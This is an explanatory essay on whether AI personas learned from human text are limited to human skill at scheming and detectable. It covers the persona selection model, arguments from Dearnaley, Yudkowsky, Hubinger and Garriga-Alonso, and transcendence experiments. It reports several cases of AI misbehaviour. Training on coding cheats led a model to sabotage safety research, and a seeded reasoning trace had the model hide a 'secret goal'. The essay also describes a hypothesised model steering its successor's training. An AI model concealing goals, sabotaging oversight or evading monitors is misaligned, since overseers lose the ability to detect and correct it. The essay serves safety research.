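# Whether characters learned from human text are limited to human skill and can be caught

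## What is the argument that a villain learned from human text is only human?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast collection of human writing, and to continue that writing well, it has to reproduce how people talk, plan and deceive. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models with further training. Some researchers therefore describe an AI assistant as a character that a language model plays, and some worry that training could produce a character that has harmful goals and is willing to lie about them. One reply is that the danger is limited because a villain learned from human writing can scheme only as well as humans do, and humans have long practice in catching each other.

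### How a model comes to play a character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a novel, a news article, a forum thread or a piece of code, and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which is the model before any further training. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive piece of a document yields a probability for the whole document. The base model's prior is how likely it makes different texts and the characters in them.

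Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of arithmetic. A model given "347 × 28" and the start of a worked solution can continue correctly only if it has some grasp of long multiplication. Predicting what people in a text will do is a similar problem. The researchers gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. In the model's continuation, David has been secretly pursuing the same job for months, and he writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda believes, and that she does not know he is pursuing the job. A persona is a character like this, with traits, goals and beliefs that a model can simulate.

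The persona and the model are different things, as Hamlet and Shakespeare are. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same work, uses the comparison with Hamlet to explain why it makes sense to discuss a persona's psychology without assuming that the underlying program has one. Mistakes can come from either the character or the author. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be ignorant, or may not know any better. To Marks and colleagues, many of the odd errors AI assistants make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", seem to come from the model's ignorance rather than the persona's.

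A base model already acts as a crude assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", because the most likely continuation is then a helpful answer. This is conditioning, which means narrowing the prior to the continuations that fit some evidence. Post-training, meaning all later training, goes further in the same direction by rewarding some of the Assistant's answers and discouraging others. Marks and colleagues think that each rewarded answer serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, and that the model moves towards the sort of character who would have given it.

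An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can go wrong. Suppose the base model gives a 99 per cent probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and 1 per cent that it is a malicious one. The honest programmer would cheat on a task once in a thousand times, and the malicious one half the time. Rewarding one cheating answer multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer: 0.99 × 0.001 for the honest programmer and 0.01 × 0.5 for the malicious one. The malicious programmer now has about 83 per cent of the total, and after a second such answer more than 99.9 per cent. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't establish that post-training is strictly equivalent to conditioning. Still, Anthropic reports a result that fits this pattern. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research and express a desire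 for world domination. When the training instructions explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire for world domination did not appear, presumably because cheating on request isn't a sign of bad character.

Marks and colleagues call the general idea the persona selection model. The idea is that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a variety of personas drawn from its data, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the resulting model behaves. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they credit earlier writers going back to 2022.

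The characters a model learns from human text include villains. In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of" and let the model finish the sentence. It chose making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue machines in stories about AI takeover. The character then wrote that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought the matter up. The episode is no evidence that Claude wants paperclips, since the researchers supplied the words "secret goal". It does show what kind of villain the model readily produces from its training, and some people find that villain hard to fear because it writes its secrets down.

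### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reassuring argument has five steps:

1. Post-training selects a persona from the prior.
2. The model learned that prior from human text.
3. So the persona has at most human skill at scheming, that is, at pursuing a goal covertly while hiding it from those who would object.
4. People catch schemers of human skill in time, before they do irreversible harm.
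5. So a wrongly selected villain is a manageable failure.

The conclusion needs both step 3, the competence claim, and step 4, the detectability claim. A superhuman schemer might escape notice no matter how good the police are at catching ordinary criminals, and a schemer limited to human skill is not reassuring if human schemers usually get away with it.

The competence claim does not follow from the first two steps alone. It also assumes that a model cannot compose a character more capable than the people whose writing it studied. "Human skill" also covers a wide range. Human text includes the work of the best confidence tricksters, spies and chess players, so the first two steps could support at most a limit near the top of the human range. The argument therefore requires that people can catch even the most skilled schemers before the damage is done, whereas the detectability claim sounds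 most plausible for ordinary embezzlers.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "human-like", which can refer to motives, to skill, or to the chance of being caught. David has a human motive, since he wants a promotion and is ashamed to say so. If he could read every message in the company and draft a thousand tailored references in an evening, he would have the same ambition but far more skill than an office rival. Even with ordinary skill, he would be caught within a week if his employer could print out his thoughts, but he might go undetected for years if he ran the system that keeps the firm's records. If we know that a persona has human motives, we can predict what it is likely to want, but how well it pursues that and who notices depend on the abilities of the underlying model and how it is monitored.

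### Who holds which part

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to grow out of familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, and they hope that this familiarity will make audits easier. They don't claim that skill will be limited to a human level. They predict human-like intentions, but say that execution is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities". They use this to explain why assistants do worse than people in odd places, for example by ranking 9.11 above 9.9, but a limit set by the LLM's abilities need not be at the human level. They also ask the reader to imagine personas that are superintelligences. Someone can therefore accept the persona selection model in full and still reject the claim that a villain learned from human text has only human skill.

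Marks and colleagues are also unsure how far the first step holds. At one extreme, the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and every goal in its output belongs to some persona. At the other, the "shoggoth" view (named after a shapeless alien monster), the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate view, the model has learned a simple mechanism for switching among personas, perhaps to keep users engaged, although no single persona has that aim. If a harmful goal belongs to no persona, the fact that personas come from human text does little to limit it. Marks and colleagues did not find their account less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they are unsure whether that will last, since heavier post-training gives a model more room to learn things that no persona supplied. One common way to limit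 such drift is the KL penalty, which penalizes a model during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for moving its output probabilities away from those of the base model.

Roger Dearnaley is the clearest advocate of the cap on skill. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley (2023) argues that a very large model would portray an average person with uncanny accuracy, but that the person portrayed would still be average. His target is "foom", slang for a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He does not conclude that a character of human ability is harmless. When a reader objected that human-level minds running at great speed and in many copies could change the world without being any cleverer, Dearnaley agreed, provided that they were cheap and fast. He supports step 3 with qualifications, but his concession is a problem for step 5.

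The whole argument, or something close to it, appears in a dispute between Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher formerly at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) lists three ways a model might end up with bad goals, with the odds he gave each at the beginning of 2024. He put the chance that pretraining alone would become a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 per cent, and has since lowered it to between 1 and 5. He gave 10 to 15 per cent to reinforcement learning that inadvertently selects a misaligned persona, and 20 to 25 per cent to reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering resources and power, and he expects that enough of this training would build a coherent agent with long-term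 goals of its own, rather than draw out a persona that the base model already contained.

These are one researcher's judgements from early 2024. He gives no new numbers for the two larger risks, though he still calls long-horizon training the most concerning. His distinction between the three risks is more useful than his estimates. The claim that a villain is only human addresses misaligned personas. Step 1 doesn't apply to an agent built by long-horizon training, so even if every step were sound, the argument would not reduce the largest of the three risks by Hubinger's own estimates.

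Garriga-Alonso answered in a comment under the post. He wrote that misaligned personas "come from the pre-training distribution and are human-level". A model can guess at what a superintelligence would do, but its training data contain no meaningful amount of superintelligent behaviour, so he expected such guesses to sound clever but be incoherent. Bad personas would therefore probably misbehave in ways that people can verify, and the stakes might rise but would stay manageable. Later in the comment he lists "stamping out the human-level misaligned personas" as one of several safeguards, along with monitors that read a model's written reasoning and help from earlier, well-behaved models. He supports step 5 with a claim about the pace of progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news article on the growing optimism about alignment, quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many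 times and still be OK". He argues that progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to build, so no single release will give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Garriga-Alonso adds that the models of the time were not clever enough to hide scheming in their written reasoning, and that nobody had yet seen them scheme there to take over the world. He describes himself in that essay as fairly, not fully, convinced.

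Hubinger concedes much of this for now. The misaligned personas found so far were easy to spot, he agrees, because they spelled out their bad intentions in their reasoning and invented scenarios were enough to bring them out. He calls this the easy version of the problem. As models improve, he expects training to favour personas modelled on what a real superintelligent AI might do over personas from fiction, and the new ones could be much better at concealment. So the two men roughly agree about the villains of 2025, but disagree about whether the limit to human skill comes from the source text or from the models built from it so far.

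The lack of superhuman examples in the training data can also support the opposite conclusion. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (2026) grants the persona selection model for the sake of argument and agrees that a base model's training data contains no examples of a superintelligence. Bostock reasons that if developers nonetheless train the model past human ability, the character must develop in a direction for which human writing gives no guide, and its values may not survive the change. Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, thinks training is unlikely to overcome the gap in the data.

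It is also unclear how capable a villain must be before its failure stops being manageable. In the discussion under his post, Hubinger accepted that a single new model was unlikely to be able to seize power directly. He worried instead that developers will use their models to design the next ones, and that a misaligned model could steer that research so that its successor shares its goals, then leave seizing power to the successor. Garriga-Alonso replied that there would be plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of the previous one. He expected sabotage to show up in the model's written reasoning or be detected by probes that look for deception in its internal states. But such a model would only have to outwit the people and programs that check its research, and human skill might be enough for that.

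## Does training on human text cap skill at the human level?

The competence claim starts from a common intuition that a model has no reason to learn anything people don't already know, because people wrote the text and the model only learns to continue it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short essay about hypothetical future versions of OpenAI's GPT models, grew out of a party conversation in which someone made this argument. The person argued that the internet contains no proofs of difficult theorems that nobody has proved, so a model could predict the internet without being able to prove them. They gave up the argument within minutes, but there is a more careful version.

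### Dearnaley's case for a cap

In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley accepts that a character can't be cleverer than the model's computing capacity allows, because the model does the character's thinking. But spare capacity doesn't make an average character cleverer. He imagines a model with ten times the capacity it needs to simulate a person with an IQ of 100, which he labels an IQ of 1000. When continuing ordinary text, the model would never produce a character who used all that capacity, because nobody with an IQ over 200 has written anything for it to learn from.

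Developers can then use prompts and further training to ask for someone cleverer than anyone in the data. Dearnaley, the clearest advocate of a cap, thinks that good use of the small amount of text by people with IQs up to about 160 might let a model extrapolate to 180 "probably", 200 "maybe" and 220 "perhaps", and he allows 240 to be generous. He offers no experiment to support these numbers, and because IQ only ranks people, a score of 240 would not mean being 2.4 times as clever as average. Taken at face value, though, the numbers don't put the cap at the human level. About one person in 20 million, or a few hundred people alive today, would score 180 or more on the usual scale, and probably nobody has ever reached 240.

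Dearnaley expects extrapolation to stop there because some features of a cleverer mind are much easier to predict than others. The easiest, which he calls zeroth-order effects, are that it solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The first-order effects are that it knows more words and skills, and reliably solves problems that the less clever mind solves only occasionally. The second-order effects are abilities that the less clever mind lacks completely, which are hard to predict without an example. It is even harder to predict how these new abilities combine, and what such a mind would have learned by growing up among equals, with teachers and predecessors as clever as itself. Dearnaley thinks the effects that are hard to predict matter far more than the easy ones.

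That is plausible for inventing new technology, but the easy effects may matter more for scheming than he allows. A liar with an ordinary imagination who works quickly, knows a lot and almost never contradicts himself would be a serious problem for any investigator who relies on liars making mistakes.

Dearnaley sees only one reasonable way to get past an IQ of 240, which is for characters at that level to write a new internet for the next model to learn from. He assumes that simulating them takes a model at least 2.4 times as large as one that simulates people with an IQ of 100. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size and data, a model 2.4 times as large also needs about 2.4 times as much text. Each page takes 2.4 times as much computation to generate, so the new internet would take nearly six times as much as generating the first one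 would have. The first internet actually required almost no computation, because people had already written it. In general, characters who are *k* times cleverer take *k*² times as much computation to train, so even if computers become *k* times faster in the meantime, each round takes *k* times as long as the last. Dearnaley admits that he chose his assumption about computer speed partly because it gives an interesting result, and he points to the word "May" in his title. His argument is against runaway self-improvement, and it doesn't rule out a villain with an IQ of 240.

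Dearnaley later added what he called a significant proviso. In mathematics, simulated physical tasks and perhaps coding, a computer can check an answer quickly. A proof checker, for example, accepts a correct formal proof whoever or whatever wrote it. A model can therefore produce many attempts and train on the ones that pass, and Dearnaley thinks this might take it far beyond human ability. He doubts that the method covers enough of science for a runaway increase in ability, and suggests that there might be AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1000 long before there are AI scientists of similar ability. Only some parts of scheming can be checked this way. A computer can immediately check whether a particular monitoring program raised an alarm, but it can't quickly check whether a ten-year fraud would succeed.

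### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

The best-known reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this task is not capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text.

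One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a short string of characters that looks random. A computer can run the function forwards in an instant, but nobody has a practical way to run a good one backwards. Suppose a web page lists a hash and then the phrase that produced it. Whoever made the page only had to choose a phrase, run the function and paste the two in that order. A model reads the hash first, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the phrase. The same problem arises when a page gives the product of two large prime numbers before the primes themselves. Predicting such text takes more skill than any human has, even though writing it takes no special skill.

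Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but he argues that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has passed the ability of the people who wrote the text. In the comments on his post, titotal argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human champion, and that Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that if a game record names the winner before it lists the moves, a good enough predictor that has read "white wins" must find moves that win. Titotal then conceded that a future model might beat the best human by learning what winning games look like, but still expected it to lose to Stockfish.

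The researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky on 8 and 9 April 2023. Both agree that human intelligence isn't the upper limit for predicting text, but they object to his claim that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human. Christiano compares it with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted move and wins a third of the time is unimpressive. The difficulty of perfect performance shows little about a system that is far from achieving it.

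Kulveit objects that human brains are also trained to predict, in this case what the senses will report next. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood about the universe. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also draws this parallel, and argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as AI systems. Better prediction would always help people, but they don't become all-knowing, because their brains are limited and they use them where the effort is worthwhile. Kulveit expects the same of language models. A model that could reverse a hash would score slightly better on a few strange web pages, but its capacity is usually more useful for ordinary grammar and facts. He notes that some people try hard to predict lottery numbers, and that this reveals very little about what people can do.

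Later in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant to refute only the argument from the housewarming party, that learning to imitate human text can't make a model cleverer than the text. Kulveit agreed that this argument fails. How skilled models of a given size become when trained on a given amount of text is still an empirical question. One commenter saw no reason to think that any realistic model would come close to the feats in Yudkowsky's examples. Another replied that a model could be dangerous long before it could reverse a hash, which seems right, because human schemers have never needed that ability.

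The same sceptic's better objection was that even a superhuman predictor would use its abilities to predict text. If it wrote something that manipulated people into handing over the world, that would be a prediction error, because none of the text it learned from is like that. This is close to Dearnaley's argument. Nothing Yudkowsky says about hashes refutes it, because a model can be far more capable than people and still use that capability to portray them accurately.

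### The skill of the character and the skill of the model

A model's skill can differ from that of the character it is writing. Suppose a story includes a schoolboy who always forgets to carry when he adds. To multiply 347 by 28, he correctly works out 347 × 8 = 2,776 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, but then adds them to get 8,616 instead of 9,716. A model that predicts 8,616 has reproduced the boy's work, including his mistake. The same model may be able to give the right answer in a story about his teacher, but someone who saw only the boy's homework would conclude that the model couldn't add.

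Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to predict his mistakes and can act them out without being prone to them herself. Kulveit replies that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to follow the same faulty procedure, and that truly random mistakes are as hard to guess as lottery numbers. So the model might have learned only the boy's way of adding. The homework gives only a lower bound on the model's skill.

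A gap of this kind may already exist in programming. Marks and colleagues describe a view, common among some AI developers, that base models can write high-quality code but often write worse code because their training data contain so much bad code. On this view, post-training mostly draws out an ability the model already has, which researchers call elicitation. A prompt can sometimes do the same. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests giving a model the opening moves of a chess game and stating that both players are Stockfish. If the model has learned to predict Stockfish's games, it will play at that level, but it would play badly if the same moves came with the names of two beginners.

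The extra ability matters for the villain only if a character can use it. Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. He suggests comparing a model's direct answer about how a news story will turn out with the answer it reaches by predicting a person who reasons step by step about the same story. If the second answer is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reason that they work for people. If the direct answer is better, the model has information that its human characters don't express. In 2023 Christiano thought that each was better in some ways. The direct answer drew on knowledge about news stories that people lack, but copying human reasoning seemed more useful for most economically valuable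 work. He expected a sufficiently powerful predictor to have almost no use for the human steps, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before such a predictor existed.

A villain character that reasons in human steps would roughly fit the competence claim. It would plan as people do, though it might be better at predicting how others will react, since pretraining trains a model to predict what people will say next. That possible advantage matters because a liar constantly needs to make such predictions.

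The persona selection model predicts human-like intentions but not human-level execution, so it allows for villains with human skill and villains with more. When a nonsensical string of symbols makes an assistant comply with a harmful request, Marks and colleagues compare it to a character who behaves oddly because someone got the author drunk. By the same reasoning, an unusually capable author could make a character more skilled than any human.

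### Finished drafts and unknown results

Nothing so far shows that a model that only imitates people will exceed them in practice. It plausibly could in two ways, even without pooling the knowledge of many experts.

The first arises because published text hides the time that went into it. A scientific paper or a Wikipedia article may have taken a group of people weeks of argument and revision, but the model sees only the final version. It has to predict each word with a fixed and fairly small amount of computation. Yudkowsky observes that a person can take an hour over the verses of a rap battle, while training rewards a model for predicting them on the fly. (Some people can improvise rap too, as Kulveit points out, but few can improvise a scientific paper.)

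Dearnaley agrees about this, although he argues for a cap. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, he expects a very capable base model to write text of this quality in a single pass without editing, an ability he calls superhuman. In the comments, he says that a large enough model should rapidly produce flawless text that would take a team of typical people days or weeks. The quality would still be that of a good human team, but a single character could produce it at once. If an employer questioned David, the rival from the last section who wrote the lukewarm reference, he would have to improvise and might contradict something he had written earlier. A character with the skill Dearnaley describes could answer immediately with an account as polished and consistent as one a careful person had spent a week preparing.

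The second way depends on people often writing down things they didn't know beforehand. The results section of a scientific paper, for example, reports what happened in an experiment. As a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarks, people wouldn't have needed to run the experiment if they could have predicted the results. News reports and records of share prices are similar. Events in the world determine the content of these texts, so a model has to learn about the world as well as the writers to predict them well. A reader of Dearnaley's essay made the same argument against him, saying that a model would need to understand politics and economics better than any person does to predict an ordinary social media post from a year in the future.

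Kulveit's warning about limited resources applies fully here. Training rewards a model for predicting the results of experiments, but this doesn't mean that the model can predict them. These writers offer arguments about incentives and don't measure how well models do it. Some results may also be impossible to work out from existing text, however clever the reader. Dearnaley makes a related point about his simulated scientists, whose papers would be useless unless somebody performed the experiments. The route is therefore most promising where the relevant facts are already in the text but too scattered for any one person to notice the pattern.

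Both routes work without rewarding success at a task. The first mainly makes a character quick and polished, which a villain could use in any conversation. The second could make a character better than people at predicting how events will turn out, but it is much less certain how far it has done so in any existing model.

### Text that no human wrote

The argument for a cap also assumes that the training text comes only from humans, which was never quite true. The internet had games between chess engines long before it had essays by chatbots. People typed or uploaded those games, but their own chess skill didn't affect the moves. A model that learned to predict the games well would have learned something no human player could have taught it.

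Since then, chatbots have added their own writing to the web, and developers have added some on purpose. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier AI systems enters later systems' training data and appears to influence how current assistants behave. They recommend writing stories about admirable AI characters and mixing them into the training text, and Anthropic has already trained models on such material in a separate phase. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what a model could learn from human text alone "academic in 2024", because developers were using so much synthetic data and so many other training methods.

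How much this weakens the cap depends more on where the AI-written text comes from than on how much of it there is. Most chatbot essays come from models that learned from people, so adding more of them to the data does little to make the next model more skilled. But they do change which characters it learns. An assistant in a model trained today can resemble earlier assistants as well as people, and those assistants got their traits partly from post-training. A villain modelled on them might lack the familiar human motives that Marks and colleagues hope will make such characters easier to recognise.

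AI-written text that has passed a reliable check, such as engine games, machine-checked proofs and programs that pass their tests, can be better than anything people would have written. Dearnaley's proviso describes how such text comes about. A later model can learn from it by prediction alone, just as it learns from human text. Once it is in the corpus, the prior is no longer limited to human skill in the fields it covers, even before post-training.

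### What pretraining limits

Pretraining on human text makes characters of human skill the most probable. If a prompt asks a base model for a swindler, the swindler will usually be about as good at swindling as the ones in books and court reports. This limit is strongest for methods that no human has ever used, because the model has no examples of them and, if Dearnaley is right, extrapolating to them is hard. The limit is weak for familiar methods such as ordinary lying, which makes up most human scheming. Nothing in pretraining prevents a character from telling ordinary lies faster, more fluently and more consistently than any person could.

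The limit also applies to what the model is likely to write, and post-training changes that. Developers want a better-than-average programmer, so they reward the best code the model can produce. If their training went wrong in the way the last section described and selected a malicious programmer, that character would have passed the same test of skill as an honest one. He would be the most competent malicious programmer the model could portray, even if most malicious programmers in the training text were mediocre.

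## Can one character combine the skills of many experts?

A malicious programmer who wanted to steal from his employer would need to understand more than programming, such as how auditors choose which payments to examine and what excuse a manager will accept for a missing receipt. People have written about all of these subjects, and a language model learns from all of that writing. A character who drew on everything that accountants, lawyers and psychologists have written could outdo any one of those people without having any skill that humans lack. Researchers have used chess games and invented facts to test how far a model can combine its sources.

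### Outperforming every source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect its name. A model transcends its sources if it does better at a task than every person who produced its training data. To make this exact, suppose that *k* people produced the data. Choose a set of test questions, give each possible answer a score, called its reward, and write R for the average reward that a person or a model earns on the test. The model shows transcendence if

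R(model) > max{R(person 1), …, R(person *k*)}

The right-hand side is the score of the best single person. If nobody is good at all the questions, a model can pass this test without improving on the best human answer to any of them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, calls this standard "strong". His "super-strong" standard compares the model on each question with the person who answers it best. He thinks imitation can easily meet the strong standard. To meet the super-strong one, the model would have to do more than pool its sources, for example by inferring answers that no person could give. A scheming character that met only the strong standard might outmatch any investigator working alone, but a team with the right specialists could still equal it on every question.

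Zhang and colleagues prove that if everyone in the training data answers every kind of question equally often, a model can't outperform the best of them just by copying them. A perfect copy gives each person's answers equally often, so its average score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. To do better, the model needs some way to favour the better answers. One way is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, an answer with a probability of 20 per cent comes up 20 per cent of the time. Lower temperatures favour the more probable answers, and near zero the program always picks the most probable one, which is the most common answer among the people in the training data.

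To test this, the researchers trained small models on games from Lichess, a free chess website with about a billion games for January to October 2023. The training text contained only moves and results, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers capped the player ratings in each model's data at 1000, 1300 or 1500, then had the model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

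Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably well until they make a blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so few of them vote for any particular blunder.

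The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. In common positions, the players in its data chose less varied moves than those in the data with lower ceilings, so a vote had less disagreement to resolve. To explain this, the researchers argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500 player is not just a careless 2000 player. A vote can't supply an idea that no player had, though it can remove mistakes that only some of them make. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that are beyond a human expert's ability.

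### When mistakes cancel out

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the chess effect skill denoising and adds two other routes to transcendence. In skill selection, the model relies on different people for different subjects. In skill generalisation, it combines different people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could have answered.

Denoising can make a model right even when most of the people it learned from were wrong. Suppose that 100 people answer a question, each with a 20 per cent chance of being right, and that those who get it wrong choose at random among 40 wrong answers. About 20 people will give the right answer, and each wrong answer will get about two votes. A model that copies this crowd at temperature 1 is right 20 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it picks the most common answer, so it is almost always right.

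Now suppose that 30 of the 80 people who are wrong share the same misconception. Their false answer gets 30 votes and the right one gets 20, so at a temperature near zero the model gives the false answer every time. It would be right one time in five if it gave answers in the same proportions as the crowd. Adding more people who think the same way doesn't help, because the false answer stays more common than the right one.

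Abreu and colleagues tested the favourable case with roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 invented people, places and other things, which the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. Simulated experts each wrote short paragraphs from their own version of the facts, with some of the true ones replaced by random errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works in a real language model, but the researchers made the experts' errors independent, whereas human errors are often correlated.

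In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would divide its probability equally between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59 per cent. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every model size in his main experiment. He attributes the shortfall from 50 per cent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The models therefore modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed one rule. With a different type of false rule, however, the models did favour the correct answer. These models are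 also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might reject a false rule because it conflicts with everything else it has learned.

Researchers who pool the answers of several finished language models face the same problem. Pooling helps most when the models make different errors. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program learned how much weight to give each model, and the improvement came from combining models whose errors complemented each other rather than from relying on the best few. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of different models did worse than a group of copies of the best model, Google's Gemini, deliberating together. The models shared biases and Gemini was clearly better than the rest, so it had little to gain from them.

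### People who write about what they know

Skill selection can work even when people share misconceptions, as long as those who know a subject write more about it than those who don't. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.1 that transcendence requires

E[(r(*a*, *x*) − r(*b*, *x*)) × (g(*a* | *x*) − g(*b* | *x*))] > 0

Here *x* is a question and r(*a*, *x*) is the average reward that *a* earns on it. The term g(*a* | *x*) is the probability that a text about *x* comes from *a*, and E means the average over the test questions. In words, experts who write more about a question must tend to answer it better.

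Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly but only 30 per cent of accounting questions, and an accountant has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60 per cent. If the lawyer wrote 80 per cent of the text about law and the accountant 80 per cent of the text about accounting, a model that copied its training text would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent on both subjects. It would beat both of its sources without any change in temperature. The expression in the theorem is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is above zero. If each had written half the text on both subjects, the expression would be zero and the model would score 60 per cent, the same as both experts.

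The condition is necessary for transcendence but doesn't guarantee it. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote most of the text on both, the expression would still be positive, but copying some of the accountant's answers would only lower the model's score.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert correct knowledge of only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. They varied a number, α, between 0.8 and 1 to control how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share *s* of the facts in an area wrote down each fact there with probability α*s* + (1 − α). With α at 1, experts wrote nothing about areas in which they were always wrong. With α at 0.8, they still wrote down a fifth of the facts in such areas, all of them false. With enough experts,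 the models came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Accuracy rose as α did. But even with α at 0.8, the experts were much more careful than many people who write online, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the effect disappears when writers are less careful.

Cunningham thinks that on most subjects people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist when asked about water and like an entomologist when asked about insects. He expects this selection to work badly for subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most are often the least accurate.

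A model might also learn which writers to trust. *REALM* (2026), which presents a method for training language models on answers of uneven quality, argues that knowing who gave each answer is enough. No one has to label the answers as good or bad, because the method estimates each person's expertise from the answers themselves. However, it treats a poor answer as a random guess, so a large group with the same misconception could presumably be mistaken for experts. Web pages often carry an author's name or at least a recognisable style, which would give an ordinary language model similar information, but *REALM* does not show that pretraining uses it.

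### Facts that nobody put together

Skill generalisation can produce answers that nobody in the training data knew, which denoising and selection cannot do. Suppose one person knows only that someone called Glimmerhold died in a place called Galadron Abyss, and another knows only who heads the government there. Neither could answer the question "Who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died?", but a model that learned from both might. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it means combining two facts.

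Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts from experts who each knew one area. The training data also included 80,000 two-hop questions with answers, in which both facts came from the same expert's area. The researchers then asked two-hop questions that needed facts from two different areas, which no expert could have answered. The model got 34 per cent right, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing from how often names and relations occur together. It knew almost all the single facts but often failed to connect them. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the score only to 37 per cent, but letting the model write down the linking name before it answered raised the score above 60 per cent. Writing out intermediate steps like this, called chain of thought, splits a question that no expert could answer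 into two that individual experts could.

Abreu and colleagues also explain why a model might learn to connect facts. It could memorise the answer to every two-hop question it sees, which takes one entry per question, or it could store each single fact once and learn a general rule for chaining them, which takes as much space as some fixed number of entries. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn the rule once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by more than that number. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the rule should have been the simpler solution unless it took up a great deal of space. A score of 34 per cent suggests that real training follows this reasoning only loosely.

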